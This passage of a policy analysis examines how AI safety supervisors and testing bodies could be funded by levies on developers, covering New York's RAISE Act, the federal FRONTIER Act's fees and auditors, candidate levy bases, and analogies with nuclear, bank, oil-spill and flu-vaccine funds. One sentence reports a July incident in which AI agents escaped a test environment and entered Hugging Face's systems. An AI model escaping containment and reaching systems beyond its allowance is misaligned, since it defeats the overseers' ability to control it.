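The same department has already settled these questions for cryptocurrency companies. Blockworks' *NY Authorities To Collect More Fees From Crypto Companies* describes five bills for the 2023–24 fiscal year, with four quarterly bills based on the estimated budget of the unit that supervises the industry and a final one based on what the unit spent. Part of each company's charge depends on how much currency it holds for customers and how many transactions it carries out in New York, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The department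 sorts companies into small, medium and large on both measures. The department could do something similar for AI. The final bill would correct a bad estimate within a year, which makes the lack of a reserve less serious.

Even then, DIGIT could not spend the money without the legislature's approval, because New York's constitution forbids payments from any state fund without an appropriation. The levy gives legislators less reason to refuse, since cutting the office's spending would save money for AI developers rather than taxpayers. A governor who wanted to please the developers might favor a cut for the same reason.

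The fines for ignoring the levy are small. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its statement, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company covered. For late payment, the office can fine the developer an amount equal to what it owes. The ban on operating in the state is a stronger deterrent, because a company with customers in New York City would find it hard to ignore.

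It is also unclear whether the levy can fund work outside DIGIT. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act in court, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Suing a developer might count as "administering the obligations" in the act, but a developer could reasonably argue that it does not.

### The levy doesn't pay for testing

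DIGIT will mostly read what developers send it. The act requires developers to describe how they assess their models and whether outsiders helped, but it does not require DIGIT to test models itself. The levy covers only the cost of administering the act, so it could hardly pay for a testing laboratory.

New York has been paying for research in other ways. An AI research centre at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, started with a $30 million donation and $25 million from the system (Hoodline, *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton*, 2026). In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced a centre that would independently test frontier systems and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Unless the legislature widens the levy, testing in New York will need money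 from donors or the general budget, much as it does elsewhere.

In late October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0, that would give DIGIT much more to do. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices and risk assessments, and that DIGIT could limit the computing power developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Developers would also report quarterly on how much of their AI research they had automated.

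Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that companies can't outmatch them. He pointed to an investigation of a July incident in which AI agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside researchers on that investigation had only a few days and limited access to company information.

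If the legislature added these duties to the existing act, the cost of carrying them out would count towards the developers' shares without any new tax. That is an advantage over CAISI, whose congressional supporters kept adding work without securing the money for it. But this arrangement also gives developers another reason, a financial one, to oppose every extension of the office's role.

### The FRONTIER Act's register fee

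Representative Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the bill to make CAISI permanent, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan and four other members of Congress on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and impose more duties on developers as they grow. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "large" frontier developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

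Large developers would have to register each year and pay a fee. The under secretary would have to set the fees high enough to cover the cost of "administering this subsection", which deals only with the register. The under secretary would also have to write the rules for developers' safety plans, review incident reports and license the private bodies that assess the biggest developers, but Congress would have to fund that work through ordinary appropriations. If the register cost $1 million a year and the other work $40 million, the fees would cover about 2 percent of the total.

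Under the bill, a developer that failed to register or pay on time would owe $10,000 a day, ten times the daily fine for not filing under New York's act.

### Auditors that developers choose

Under the FRONTIER Act, most of the money for checking developers would go directly from the developers to outside auditors rather than through the government. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make the payment or its amount depend on the audit's result.

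That last rule bans a crude form of influence, but a developer could still use the more common one by replacing a strict auditor the next year, as factories could under Gujarat's old system.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An auditor checks whether the company kept to its plan, while an IVO judges whether the plan and the company's other precautions are good enough. The IVO would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another week to say whether the response was adequate. The developer would have to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and explain any redactions.

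The bill has some real protections against lenient IVOs. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and government rules would require it to report its funding sources. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to put its concerns in writing. The under secretary could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one.

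These protections work only if someone finds the mistakes. The under secretary may order repeat assessments but doesn't have to, and the bill provides no fee to fund the staff who would read them. An IVO would know only that a possibly short-staffed government office might check its work, whereas auditors in Gujarat's redesigned system could expect random rechecks.

IVOs would also have broad immunity from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. There is a reasonable case for this, since few organisations would accept the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But IVOs would then face less legal pressure than financial auditors do, which makes the licensing office more important.

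In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks "truly independent verification". The sponsors seem to have expected this kind of problem. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. However, the first report would be due a year after the bill became law, before any developer had to hire an IVO.

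The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want them to. Even an honest IVO could approve a dangerous model if its tests were weak.

| | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
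| Who pays the public fee | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the fee covers | All costs of administering the act | The register of developers |
| How developers share the cost | Pro rata, by a measure the department chooses | Left to the under secretary |
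| Outside checks | Developers describe any they use | Yearly audit, plus an IVO for the largest |
| Who chooses and pays the checker | The developer, if it uses one | The developer |

New York has secured funding for its public supervisor but does not require independent checks. The FRONTIER Act would require them, but the supervisor would depend on yearly budgets. Congress could combine the two approaches with one change to the bill's wording, widening the federal fee to cover licensing IVOs and regularly repeating their work. However, developers who accept a small registration fee might oppose a large one.

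### Would the federal bill end New York's levy?

New York's levy would probably have little left to fund if Congress overrode the state's rules for AI developers, even if the federal law never mentioned fees. New York's act is mostly about transparency and reporting, and the levy covers the cost of administering those rules. Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement of a federal bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promises one set of national rules on disclosure, audits and risk reports to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations".

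Under the federal bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. New York would then help police AI companies without the levy that now pays for its supervision of them, so the money would presumably have to come from the state's budget.

New York's act already allows a milder way to avoid duplication. DIGIT can accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and developers that follow it need only send copies of their reports to the state. The levy would remain, and developers might pay less.

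The FRONTIER Act must pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's act takes effect, or start again in the next Congress. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, defended the "not perfect" bill as one that could pass this Congress.

New York's levy also faces a threat from the president. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm DWT wrote in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would need to persuade a judge. The White House told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, while Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

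### Fee-funded regulators in Britain and the EU

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on the most powerful AI, has proposed a regulator funded by fees on developers. Britain already funds the Financial Conduct Authority this way, through fees on financial firms. Supporters can appeal to the polluter-pays principle, and can argue that a regulator with its own income would be less exposed to the kind of reorganisation that UK AISI has gone through. Critics can reply that only a handful of companies would pay, so each would have a lot of influence over the regulator. The companies might also release their models later in Britain, or not at all, to avoid a regulator that other countries don't have.

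Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, included a power for regulators to recover their costs from the organisations they supervise, and it extended cybersecurity rules to large data centres. An AI developer with a large data centre in Britain could therefore have to pay, but the money would fund checks on the security of networks and computers, not on what the models can do.

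The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the yearly fee that the European Commission charges large online platforms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that included fees for assessing some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Each company would pay for the assessment of its own product, so these would be user fees rather than a levy. They would cover the extra cost of the assessments but would not give the AI Office general income.

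### Taxes on AI for other purposes

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has suggested a levy on AI companies' European revenue to support culture, in return for more legal certainty about training models on online material. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax", named after the small pieces of text that models process. The government might take 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it to help with job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies.

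These proposals are designed to raise or share out large amounts of money, while a levy for supervision needs to cover only the supervisor's costs. A 3 percent tax on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $600 million a year. The same developer would pay $2 million as its equal share of the hypothetical $12 million office.

The competition is mainly political. Legislators who have just passed a large AI tax may feel that the industry has paid enough, or assume that some of the proceeds will reach the testing bodies. Unless the law reserves a share for those bodies, they would have to request money each year alongside schools, hospitals and other public services. Companies might also offer to support a small safety levy if legislators dropped a larger tax, which could be good for safety but bad for people who lose their jobs.

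An equity fund would also create a conflict of interest, because it would make the public a part-owner of the companies the government supervises. If a testing body advised delaying a profitable model, the fund's shares could fall in value. Ministers counting on the dividends would therefore have a reason to prefer lenient tests.

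## Who should pay, on what base, and how much?

A very small levy on AI developers can pay for a well-staffed supervisor. A charge of about 0.02 percent on one company's chip sales would raise $100 million a year, the sum Obernolte wanted for CAISI. The choice of levy base (the quantity used to calculate each bill) therefore matters less for revenue than for who can avoid paying and how much bills vary from year to year.

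### Sharing a fixed cost

Suppose a testing office costs $20 million a year and three developers share the bill in proportion to revenue. With revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, they pay $12 million, $6 million and $2 million. If the largest leaves, the other two must cover the full $20 million, paying $15 million and $5 million. Each then pays two and a half times as much as before, although neither has grown or become more dangerous.

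A fixed rate of 0.02 percent of revenue would protect the remaining payers, who would still pay $6 million and $2 million, but the office would lose 60 percent of its income. Either the other payers, the office or taxpayers must bear the risk that a big payer leaves. AI has very few payers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs.

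The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has billed its industry like this for decades. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a budget of $971.5 million, of which the commission must recover $818.8 million, or 84 percent, from fees. About $188 million comes from hourly charges for work on a particular company's application or inspection. Most of the rest comes from annual fees, including $527.6 million for operating reactors. The commission divides that amount equally among the 95 reactors, so the annual fee for each is $5.554 million, whatever its size.

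There were 94 reactors a year earlier. The Palisades plant in Michigan then came back into operation, which saved each of the others about $59,000. If ten reactors shut and the commission's costs stayed the same, the fee for each of the remaining 85 would rise to $6.2 million.

Congress has capped a reactor's annual fee, as far as practicable, at the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, which is now $6.537 million. At today's costs, the fee would reach that cap if the number of reactors fell to 80. With fewer reactors than that, the commission would have to spend less or taxpayers would have to pay more.

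The ADVANCE Act of 2024 also moved some costs to taxpayers. Since October 2025, companies applying to build advanced reactors have paid less than half the commission's normal hourly rate ($154 instead of $337 under the 2026 rule). The lower rate leaves out overheads, and Congress covers part of the difference. This is a sensible way to help newcomers. Charging them the full rate would discourage new designs, and spreading the discount over existing reactors would make the owners of those reactors subsidise their competitors.

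However, fee income did not protect the commission's staffing. The commission expected to have about 121 fewer people working directly on its main tasks in 2026, mostly because of a government-wide resignation programme. The hourly rate rose 6 percent, largely because the commission had to spread its overheads over fewer hours of work.

### Six possible bases

Any levy base has to account for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may earn little from them, and a company that runs its own copy may never charge anyone for using it.

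| Base | How to measure it | How to avoid it | Who bears it in the end | Stability | Open-weight and foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer revenue | Company accounts | Bundle AI with other products; sell through affiliates | Customers and shareholders | Fairly steady, but few payers | Misses free models; can reach foreign firms' local sales |
| Training compute | Developers' reports and data-centre records | Train abroad; split up training runs | Developers, then customers | Jumps with each large run | Covers open-weight models; foreign training is hard to reach |
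| AI chip sales | Sellers' accounts | Smuggle chips; buy abroad; make chips in-house | Data centres and everyone who rents from them | Follows the chip market | Covers anyone using the taxed chips |
| Tokens sold | Billing records | Under-report; run a private copy | Mostly users | Volumes and prices change very fast | Misses private copies unless their users pay |
| Flat registration fee | List of developers | Stay below the threshold | Developers, especially small ones | Steady until someone leaves | Same fee for everyone who registers |
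| Charge scaled to risk | Tests and safety ratings | Hide problems; dispute ratings | Riskier developers and their customers | Changes with the ratings | Covers both if the supervisor can test the models |

Revenue is probably the best base to start with, because large companies already keep accounts that a supervisor can check. Profit would work badly because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). Under a cap based on profit, like the one in the EU's fee for large platforms, such companies would owe nothing.

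The hard part is deciding which revenue comes from AI. A search company may put a chatbot in its search results and earn the money from advertising. Developers can also sell cheaply to an affiliate that makes the profit elsewhere. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office to create a public fund of AI shares, partly addresses this by combining the AI receipts of companies under common control. A lab that spends billions on research but sells nothing would still owe nothing under a revenue levy, unless every developer above a computing threshold had to pay a minimum fee.

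Training compute is closer to what supervisors worry about, and several laws already use it to decide which models to cover, but it is an awkward base for a yearly charge. At $1 million for every 10²⁶ calculations, a developer that used 10²⁷ would pay $10 million in the year of the training run and perhaps nothing the next year, even though the supervisor would still be monitoring the model. The charge would also miss the computing power that developers can add after training to improve a model's performance.

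The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests auctioning permits for computing power and spending the proceeds on audits and evaluation, partly in countries that lack them. It concedes that "compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but a large training run might produce a weather model or a system that can break into banks.

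Tokens are hard to count. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour taxing them, but note that the number of tokens in the same sentence can vary with the model's software and the language. Models also produce tokens while reasoning that neither the user nor an auditor sees. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose that cloud companies check the counts from outside, that tax officials charge an average rate where this fails, and that auditors inspect the model's workings as a last resort. They admit that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps, so for now inspection would be necessary. This is a complex system for a $20 million office.

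A fixed charge per token would also quickly become a larger share of the price as prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, relays critics' claim that token prices have dropped about 200-fold a year for two years. If a million tokens cost $10, a one-cent charge on them adds 0.1 percent. After a 200-fold drop, they cost five cents and the same charge adds 20 percent. Charging a percentage of the price avoids this problem, but that is in effect a levy on revenue.

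The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026 to pay for public jobs, would use both measures. According to Fortune (2026), a company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever was greater, and the rates would rise with unemployment. In an interview that TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* reproduces, Casar said the double test was meant to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. For open-weight models, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the company running the model would pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. That rule suits a jobs programme, but a safety levy would need a different one because a model's danger has little to do with whether it replaces staff.

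### A small charge on chips

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or 93 percent, came from data centres. Four such quarters would bring in about $430 billion from data centres, so a 0.1 percent charge on that revenue would raise about $430 million a year. Raising $100 million would take a rate of about 0.023 percent, or roughly $9 on $40,000 worth of equipment.

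Those are worldwide sales, so a US levy on domestic buyers alone would need a higher rate. The total is also very unstable. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110 percent in a year, so a rate that would have raised $100 million at the previous year's pace would now raise $210 million. The cost of testing models is very unlikely to have risen as fast, and a slump in chip sales could cut the income while chips already in use were training more powerful models. A government using this base would do better to estimate the cost of testing first and reset the rate every year.

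Chips that a company designs for its own data centres are another problem, because nobody sells them. Google, for instance, trains its models largely on its own chips. Unless the law put an estimated value on such chips, the levy would favour the few companies rich enough to design their own.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) instead proposes charging the companies that provide computing power, and expects them to pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would then cover foreign and open-weight models running in American data centres, and no single developer could threaten to withhold much of the money. This seems the best answer so far to the open-weight problem. The drawback is fairness, since a hospital renting computers to analyse scans would help pay for supervising frontier developers.

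Economists have a broader objection to charges on chips and computing. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare these charges to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. They would rather tax what consumers buy, because a tax on something businesses use raises costs at every later stage of production. If a software firm pays tax on a model and a law firm then pays tax on the software, the second tax falls partly on the first. Korinek holds an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic, but the argument is standard economics.

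The efficiency argument is much weaker at the low rates needed to fund a supervisor. In the usual textbook model, the economic waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. A 0.02 percent charge would then cause about one ten-thousandth of the waste of a 2 percent charge on the same base. For a levy this small, ease of collection matters much more than economic efficiency.

### What deposit insurance does about risk

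Deposit insurance is the best-developed example of a charge scaled to risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) collects premiums from American banks and repays depositors when a bank fails. According to the Kansas City Fed, an established community bank pays a base rate of 0.05 to 0.32 percent, depending on its finances and its supervisors' ratings. On $1 billion subject to the charge, the safest bank would pay $500,000 a year and the riskiest $3.2 million.

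The premiums go into a fund with a legal minimum of 1.35 percent of insured deposits. The FDIC's target for 2026 is 2 percent. When setting the target, the agency's board must consider the risk of losses, the state of the economy and the need to prevent sharp swings in premiums. The fund held $150.1 billion in September 2025, or 1.40 percent of insured deposits, according to the FDIC. The ratio was 1.48 percent by mid-2026, according to an agency release that Compliance Alliance reproduces.

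In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting small banks' base premium rates by two basis points because its deposit insurance fund had passed the legal minimum, although the fund was still well below the 2 percent target. Bankers welcomed the proposal, and they may be right that the fund is large enough, but the FDIC has set premiums too low before. Most banks paid no premiums from 1996 to 2006 because the fund looked full. After the 2008 crisis the fund's balance fell below zero, and in 2009 the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

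Some losses warrant a special charge. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all their deposits, including those above the insured limit, and the FDIC billed other banks for the extra cost. The FDIC later said it planned to reduce the last instalment so that the total would roughly match the losses.

Basing AI levies on risk ratings, as the FDIC does for banks, would be premature. The FDIC had 4,379 insured institutions in September 2025 and decades of bank failures to learn from. An AI supervisor would have a handful of developers and no record linking test scores to disasters, so its ratings would be educated guesses, and developers would dispute them. Worse, if an honest incident report raised a developer's levy the following year, developers would have a reason to report less.

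The supervisor can get some of the same benefit without a rating by charging each developer for the hours its models take to review, as the nuclear commission does with its hourly fees. The first model to reach a new level of hacking skill needs the longest tests, so its developer pays the most. A later model of similar ability probably adds less danger and would need fewer new tests. The supervisor should publish its hourly rate and typical hours in advance, or developers will suspect it of inventing work.

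### When to build a reserve

Banks pay into a fund in advance because bank failures come in clusters, when the surviving banks are least able to pay. But most of a testing body's costs, such as salaries and routine tests, recur every year, so a yearly levy can cover them. A large balance would mainly tempt politicians to take the money for other uses.

A modest reserve would still be useful. Suppose the developers funding the $20 million office pay in two instalments, and the largest developer leaves after paying the first. The office is then $6 million short halfway through the year. A reserve of about that size would let it finish its tests while the supervisor recalculated the shares. The reserve could also pay for an urgent investigation, and a special charge could refill it afterwards. The law could cap the reserve at six months' costs and deduct any excess from the next year's bills.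 Developers would then have less reason to complain that the office was hoarding their money.

A fund to compensate victims of an AI disaster would be a form of insurance, and far larger than the testing budget. Combining the two would be unwise because one large payout could leave the testers without salaries.

### Keeping up with harder tests

Indexing the nuclear waste fee to consumer prices would have prevented much of its loss in real value, but an AI levy indexed the same way would not keep up with AI salaries or the cost of longer tests. Thomas suggests roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer. At that rate, an office with a $20 million annual budget could employ 20 engineers but would have nothing left for computing power.

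An index based on the workload would follow costs more closely:

yearly budget = fixed costs + (number of models to test × average cost of testing one)

Suppose the office has fixed costs of $8 million and tests ten models at $1.2 million each, for a total of $20 million. The next year there are 15 models, and the average test costs $1.8 million because the models can do longer tasks. The office now needs $35 million, but raising its budget by 3 percent for inflation would give it only $20.6 million. If the developers' combined revenue doubled that year from $100 billion to $200 billion, a $35 million budget would take 0.0175 percent of it, down from 0.02 percent.

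The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require testing by CAISI before a model's release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI lacked the funding to keep up, models could be released before it had finished testing them.

The office could inflate the formula's result because it influences both numbers. It could design needlessly elaborate tests or count every minor update as a new model. An outside auditor should check the costs, and the law could limit how much the budget may rise without a legislative vote. With a limit of 50 percent a year, the office could raise its budget to $30 million on its own but would have to ask the legislature for the other $5 million. Thomas prefers upper and lower bounds set as percentages of spending on computing power. These are simpler to administer, but that spending could grow much faster than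 the cost of testing, and the lower bound would then force the office to collect money it did not need.

The thresholds that decide who pays also need updating. Sanders's bill covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations and would have the Treasury adjust the figure every year as training methods become more efficient. Without these adjustments, developers could eventually build equally capable models below the threshold and stop paying.

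### Would a levy protect the largest firms or drive them abroad?

Flat fees favour large firms. If the three developers in the example split the $20 million equally, each would pay about $6.7 million, a share of revenue six times as large for the smallest as for the largest. Charging in proportion to revenue solves this. A revenue threshold can create a smaller version of the same problem, because a company that earns one dollar over the threshold owes a full bill. The levy could apply only to revenue above the threshold, so that bills rise gradually from zero.

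Thomas warns that established developers have an interest in where the threshold falls, because it determines who bears the costs and, in the industry body he proposes, who votes on the rules. The supervisor should therefore set the threshold. The staff time that tests and reports require is likely to be a more serious burden for newcomers. Taxpayers could pay for part of that time, much as they cover $10.4 million of the nuclear commission's costs that small companies would otherwise owe.

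On whether a levy would drive developers abroad, Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms and inventors respond to tax rates. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports similar warnings about data centres from two American think tanks, the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute, but these concern policies that block construction and the loss of valuable tax breaks. A developer with $60 billion in revenue would hardly move its researchers to save $12 million, and if the levy applied to local sales, moving would save nothing unless the company also gave up its local customers. Charges on training are easier to escape, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

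A company might leave to avoid the tests themselves, particularly if the tests delayed its releases. Strict supervision has this drawback largely regardless of who pays for it.

### Can developers buy legitimacy?

Some developers want to pay. In the summer of 2026, Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a supervised standards body modelled on the one that American stockbrokers fund. A critic could reasonably suspect that they hope to buy a reputation for safety and some influence over the rules for a tiny share of their revenue. A compulsory payment would not look generous, and a published formula would leave less to bargain over. A company could still advertise that a public body has tested its models, so the law should forbid developers from presenting a test as an endorsement.

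The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* goes further by allowing industry money to pay for shared testing tools, but not for deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". This is stricter than the evidence on industry-funded regulators requires, but it would be cheap, because writing standards costs much less than running the tests. If standards took $2 million of the $20 million, taxpayers could cover that part and developers the other $18 million. But the standards would then depend on a yearly vote, and a legislature could hold up the whole system by refusing to fund them.

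## Can a levy work when the risk crosses borders?

A levy can work across borders if payers would lose something they want by refusing to pay. Companies that receive oil by sea have paid for tanker spills in other countries since 1978, and flu vaccine makers help fund the laboratories that supply them with virus samples. Funding nuclear inspections through a treaty obligation has worked less well, and the inspection budget barely grew for almost two decades. AI has no comparable arrangement.

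### Why countries leave the testing to others

If UK AISI finds a flaw in an American model and the developer fixes it, users everywhere are safer, but only British taxpayers have paid for the test. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million a year and prevents expected losses of $300 million, spread evenly over five countries. Each country gains $60 million, so none would pay for the programme alone, although together they gain three times what it costs. If one country gained $140 million, it would have reason to pay for all of it, and the other four would be protected without paying. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this pattern in NATO in 1966, when the largest members were paying a disproportionate share of defence costs.

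AI testing doesn't quite fit the theory. Britain spends several times as much on UK AISI as the United States spends on CAISI, even though most of the leading developers are American. A government may want its own experts, early warning of threats or some influence over the rules, and it gets these only by doing the testing itself.

Governments also have little power over foreign developers with no staff or sales in their country. Another government can interrupt even voluntary access, as happened when UK AISI got no new American models for 17 days.

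### How oil companies pay for spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds compensate people and governments when a tanker spills oil in a member country. The shipowner's insurer normally pays first, up to a limit, and the Funds cover further losses. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Funds have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978. The main fund has 123 member countries, and 34 of them also belong to a supplementary fund for very large spills.

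Governments manage the Funds, but the oil industry pays. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in one year gets a bill directly from the Funds. IOPC Funds (2025) give the formula:

levy per tonne = total to be raised ÷ tonnes received in all member countries

The latest levy for running costs and smaller claims was £8 million, or about 0.55 pence a tonne across 1.445 billion tonnes of oil. A refiner that received 10 million tonnes therefore owed about £55,000. Separate levies for three large spills brought the total due in March 2026 to £34.5 million, or roughly 2.4 pence a tonne, while a tonne of crude costs hundreds of pounds.

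The charge is hard to avoid. It depends on where the oil arrives, not where a ship loaded it. Oil that lands in a non-member country and then travels overland into a member country also counts. After a large spill, the Funds bill companies based on the oil they received in the year before it, so a company can't reduce its share by importing less afterwards. If claims are lower than expected, the Funds return the surplus to the companies. After the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, the Funds levied £118 million and later returned £51.2 million.

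These bills vary too much to pay for a permanent staff of testers. The *Prestige* spill off Spain in 2002 led to a levy of £75 million due in March 2004 alone. In four of the 30 years from 1996 to 2025, the main fund levied nothing for its general costs. This variation is reasonable for compensation, because a fund needs most of the money only after a spill.

### Countries that don't report

The Funds can bill only the companies they know about, and they rely on governments to report who received how much oil. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic's went back 26 years, according to IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). If a country doesn't report its large importers, other contributors pay slightly more. By November 2025, contributors had paid 99.58 percent of everything the main fund had ever levied, according to the meeting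 record by IOPC Funds (2025), but this excellent collection rate excludes the bills that the Funds could not send.

The Funds cannot fine a country, but they hold back any compensation due to its government if its reports or its companies' payments are two years behind. They still pay claimants such as fishermen and hotel owners. This applied to 15 countries in February 2026, according to IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026). One was Russia, where claims from two spills in 2024 are still open. Another 21 countries could still receive compensation but, like those 15, could not sit on the committee that decides claims.

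In March 2025 the Funds also began invoicing for unreported oil based on their own estimates. Panama and Senegal completed their overdue reports that year, so the pressure seems to work on some governments. A country that fails to report is liable for any money the Funds lose as a result, but the Funds had no good way to make it pay. IOPC Funds' *Measures Encouraging the Submission of Oil Reports* (2025) proposed holding back compensation in these cases too. Members agreed in November, although one delegation objected that the treaties don't allow the Funds to defer valid claims at all.

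Iran says it wants to pay but can't because sanctions block the bank transfers. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that the Funds have waived Iran's interest since 2023 and still cover spills there. A global AI fund could face the same difficulty with developers in sanctioned countries.

### What happens if a big payer leaves?

India received 17 percent of the oil in 2024, more than any other member, and wants to renegotiate. IOPC Funds' *Review of 1992 Civil Liability and Fund Conventions* (2025), a paper submitted by India, says that ten countries contributed nearly 73 percent of the money in 2023 while members all over the world benefited. It argues that oil producers should contribute, and that the 150,000-tonne threshold unfairly spares small importers. India withdrew the paper on the first day of the November meeting and asked to discuss it at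 a later meeting.

If India left, the general levy on everyone else would rise by about a fifth. But India would lose the Funds' protection for its own long coastline, which gives it a strong reason to stay, even if it complains. The United States is only an observer, and China has joined only on behalf of Hong Kong. Both have national funds instead. The system works without them because it compensates only damage in member countries. The main benefit of AI testing is much harder to withhold from countries that don't join.

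One way to keep a dominant payer might be to cap its share temporarily, as the supplementary fund did. When the fund first charged its members, Japan had received almost 32 percent of the oil, but the treaty limited its share to 20 percent and companies elsewhere paid the difference. The limit ended once the fund had grown large enough. An AI fund could offer a similar cap to a country with most of the developers, though the other members would have to accept higher bills.

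### Flu vaccine makers and virus samples

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). It objected that companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011), under which countries share viruses that could cause a flu pandemic and in return get better access to vaccines and other benefits.

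Companies that use WHO's flu laboratory network pay a total of $28 million a year, a sum originally set at half of the network's running costs. WHO sends a yearly questionnaire to find out who should pay. It goes to existing contributors, organisations that do flu research and everyone listed in its database as having received virus samples. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* says each manufacturer's share takes account of its "nature and capacities". That leaves more room for bargaining than a price per tonne. Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012) reported that WHO's advisers were still discussing the formula with industry in October 2012, more than a year after countries adopted the framework.

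WHO's secretariat for the framework gets 10 percent of the money. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, the spending plan for 2024 to 2030, allocates 70 percent of the rest to pandemic preparation and 30 percent to a reserve for pandemic response. In a full year, the secretariat gets $2.8 million, preparation about $17.6 million and the reserve about $7.6 million. Eight outside experts review the plans for preparation, and WHO makes the final decision. The companies that pay don't choose the projects.

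Early results were mixed. The number of countries that regularly shared viruses rose from 90 in 2014 to 128 at the end of 2015, above the target of 108. But only 12 of the 43 countries chosen for extra help had a working system for spotting unusual outbreaks, up from eight. WHO had also spent only 77 percent of the preparation money it distributed in those two years. An AI testing body that suddenly received new income could also struggle to hire people fast enough to use it.

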